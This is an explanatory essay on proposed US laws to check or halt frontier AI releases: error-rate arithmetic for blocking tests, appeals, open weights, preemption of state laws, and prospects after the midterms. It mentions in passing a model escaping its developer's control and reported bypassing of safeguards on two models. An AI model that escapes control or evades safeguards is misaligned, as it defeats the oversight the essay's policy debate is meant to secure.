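Any test that officials use to block models will let some dangerous ones through and stop some safe ones. Suppose (all figures invented) that 10 of every 100 new models would cause a disaster if released as they are. The government's test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the safe models. It would stop eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, and let two dangerous ones through.

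If each stop delays a release by a month and costs $500 million, the 17 delays cost $8.5 billion. Blocking is then worthwhile if the average disaster it prevents would have cost more than:

$8.5 billion ÷ 8 ≈ $1.1 billion

If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the same test stops on average 0.8 dangerous models and 9.9 safe ones, and the figure rises to about $6.7 billion. The case for blocking depends heavily on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, and the calculation probably overstates the cost of delay to society, because a rival makes some of the sales that a delayed company loses.

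Officials also feel more pressure to avoid allowing a disaster than to avoid needless delay, because the public notices disasters but hardly anyone notices a medical discovery that came a month late. Critics of drug regulation have long complained that this makes regulators too slow. In AI, the companies' lobbying and worries about China push officials toward allowing releases.

High harm thresholds, like those in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, reduce the number of safe models that officials stop. They also prevent officials from acting on serious dangers that fall below the threshold, so a model that would help thieves steal $200 million from banks could stay on sale.

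### Political misuse and appeals

A government could use its power over releases to punish a company it dislikes or favour one it likes. This is a realistic worry in the United States, where the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether to stop a release. The secretary would have to consult the department's new under secretary for AI security but wouldn't need that official's agreement.

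The FRONTIER Act has several protections against this. The secretary would have to give written reasons for an order and state what would end it. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. These protections would help a company that officials had treated unfairly, but nobody would have a similar way to challenge an official who let a friend's dangerous model through.

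Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, so the model is off the market during the appeal, and the company can lose a lot of money even if it wins. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the judge rules. The better arrangement depends on which mistake is easier to repair. A company can resume sales after a wrongful halt, but a government can't reverse an attack that happens before the judge rules.

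Courts might also treat a ban on releasing a model as a ban on speech, particularly if the developer wanted to publish the weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel struck down licensing rules for publishing encryption code, although the court later withdrew the decision. People can't read model weights to learn an idea, as they can with code, so the government would have a better argument than it did in *Bernstein*.

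Some companies may prefer a narrow legal power to the informal pressure they already face. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found that their safeguards could be bypassed. That account comes from a small news site and needs better confirmation. If it is right, officials can already restrict a model without any of these bills. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would limit the government as well as the companies.

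### Internal use, foreign models and open weights

A check before release comes too late for a model that does harm during internal testing or use, as in the Hugging Face breach. As MeriTalk describes the American AI Security Act, release or deployment triggers the NSA's review, so a company could probably keep using a model internally while it waited for the result. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use and training, which makes it more useful against a model that escapes its developer's control but also gives officials power over research.

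Officials also can't stop a foreign company from releasing a model abroad. American companies would be more constrained, since the FRONTIER Act covers foreign as well as domestic commerce. If a Chinese developer published the weights of an equally capable model, anyone could use it whatever U.S. officials decided. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities. A 60-day delay would therefore normally end well before an open-weight model caught up, and defenders could use that time to fix vulnerable software. Blocking a model for a year would achieve much less, because by then attackers could probably download something similar.

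The argument for a check before release is strongest for open-weight models. A developer can switch off a closed model if officials discover after release that it is dangerous, but nobody can make every user delete published weights. The FRONTIER Act would treat publishing a model's weights as a substantial modification, so a company that had previously sold only access would have to publish a new report. But it could do so on the day it released the weights, when a warning would be useless. A sensible compromise would be to require advance review for open-weight releases above a threshold and use emergency orders for closed models. Supporters of open models would rightly object that this favours closed companies, so the compromise is justified only if being unable to recall a model is reason enough to treat the two differently.

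### Overriding state laws

Many of these proposals would also stop states from regulating the same risks. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks. Its sponsors are targeting California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to FedScoop, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the bill, argues that fifty different state laws would make the United States fall behind China.

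Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the override in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The group later said the FRONTIER Act was better but still needed critical changes (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026)).

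A more practical problem is timing, because the FRONTIER Act gives companies at least a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks. If its override of state laws took effect immediately, companies could spend that year under neither state nor federal rules. According to Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready. This would avoid the gap and still give companies a single national standard.

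Trahan now proposes to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released bill text a week later, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu also opposes treating federal rules as a maximum. If federal rules are only a minimum, companies could still face different rules in different states, which Houchin wants to avoid.

### The bills after the midterm elections

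Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will expire. Lieu wants a vote on the AI Kill Switch Act before then. The other bills will probably have to start again. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cantwell may lead the Commerce Committee. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. Her new version would also require more incident reporting, and audits of how companies use AI to build better AI.

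Some Democrats want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, and his own order ruled out mandatory preclearance. Overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even without a veto, a bill usually needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. A reporting law with a narrow emergency power therefore seems more likely to pass than a law requiring companies to get permission before each release. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November,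 but Trahan's rewrite could lead some of the Republicans to drop their support.
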